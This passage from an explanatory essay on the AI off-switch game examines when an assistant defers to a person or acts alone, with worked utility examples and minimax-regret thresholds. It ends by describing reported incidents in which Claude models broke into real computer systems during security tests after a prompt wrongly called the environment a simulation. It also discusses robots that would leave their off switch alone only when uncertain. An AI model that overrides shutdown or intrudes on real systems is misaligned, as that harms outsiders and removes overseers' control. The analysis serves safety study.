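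Another objection is that the incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that even a robot that knows exactly what someone wants could need an off switch, because it could lack a fact that the person knows, and a robot can also be certain and wrong.

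In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent's incentive to ask comes from a learned reward rather than built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. The agent learns to ask when risks are high and to act on its own when it is safe, but only if the reward is right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds two requirements to uncertainty: preferences that leave some options unranked, and utilities in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others.

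The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has a program for deleting files. Only the owner knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the program is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

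| Operating system | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner learns nothing about the program from the request and so allows it to run only on version 2. The average utility is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the version 1 program immediately and asks only about the other program, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without asking, even though the owner never makes a mistake.

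The assistant can remedy this by reporting which program it has. The owner can then allow only a program that matches the system, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the best policy defer less often.

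Asking every time can also make the requests less useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a game in which the AI and the person each have private information, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. If the AI asks only in the risky case, the person can infer the risk from the request. If it also asks in the safe case, the person can't tell the two apart and may shut down a good proposal. Asking in both cases therefore lowers the payoff, even before counting the extra penalties.

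### What minimax regret changes

In the example with utilities of 10 and −20, acting has a maximum regret of 20 and switching off has a maximum regret of 10. Deferring to a person with error rate $e$ has an expected regret of 10$e$ if the action is good and 20$e$ if it is bad, so its maximum regret is 20$e$. An agent that minimizes maximum regret therefore defers whenever $e$ is below one half, while one that maximizes expected utility defers only when $e$ is below 2/11. The prior does not affect the minimax regret threshold. In Neth's hotel example, switching from expected utility to minimax regret raises the threshold from about 1.2 percent to 11 percent.

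This extra willingness to defer disappears if the feasible utility set leaves out the harmful case. Large possible benefits also make the robot less willing to defer. If the good outcome is worth 100 instead of 10, deferring has a max regret of $100e$, because the person might wrongly block the action. The max regret of acting is still 20, so the robot defers only if $e$ is below 0.2.

The robot also has to know the person's error rate. If it allows that the person might always be wrong, deferring has a maximum regret of 20, and the robot switches itself off instead. Neth makes the related point that decision rules that give special weight to the worst case can lead an agent to avoid information because it might be misleading.

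Neither Zhang and colleagues' permission rule nor the separate record of consent that Tang and colleagues propose depends on any of these numbers, because the robot never weighs the value of an unapproved side effect against the risk. The drawback is that the robot may do very little while it waits for an answer.

### A false assurance about the environment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

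The incidents can be read as failures of elicitation, although Anthropic does not analyze them that way. The prompt was evidence about the environment, just as a written reward is evidence about what its designer wants, and in these cases it was wrong. Suppose completing the test is worth 10, breaking into a real system is worth −1,000, and pausing to ask subtracts 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that the system is real, acting has an expected value of 10 − 1,010$p$, and asking someone who knows the answer has an expected value of 9.5 − 10$p$. Asking is better than acting once $p$ exceeds 1 in 2,000. If nobody is available to answer, stopping is better than acting once $p$ exceeds about 1 percent. A model that treats the prompt's assurance as certain sets $p$ to zero, which makes acting the option with the highest expected value.

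Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two alignment problems behind the incidents. In this example, motivated reasoning could lead a model to dismiss signs that the system is real and set $p$ too low, which better use of the evidence could correct. The willingness to cause harm is an error in the utilities, like that of the assistant told only to maximize free space. A model that gives no weight to harming outsiders would go ahead even at $p = 1$.
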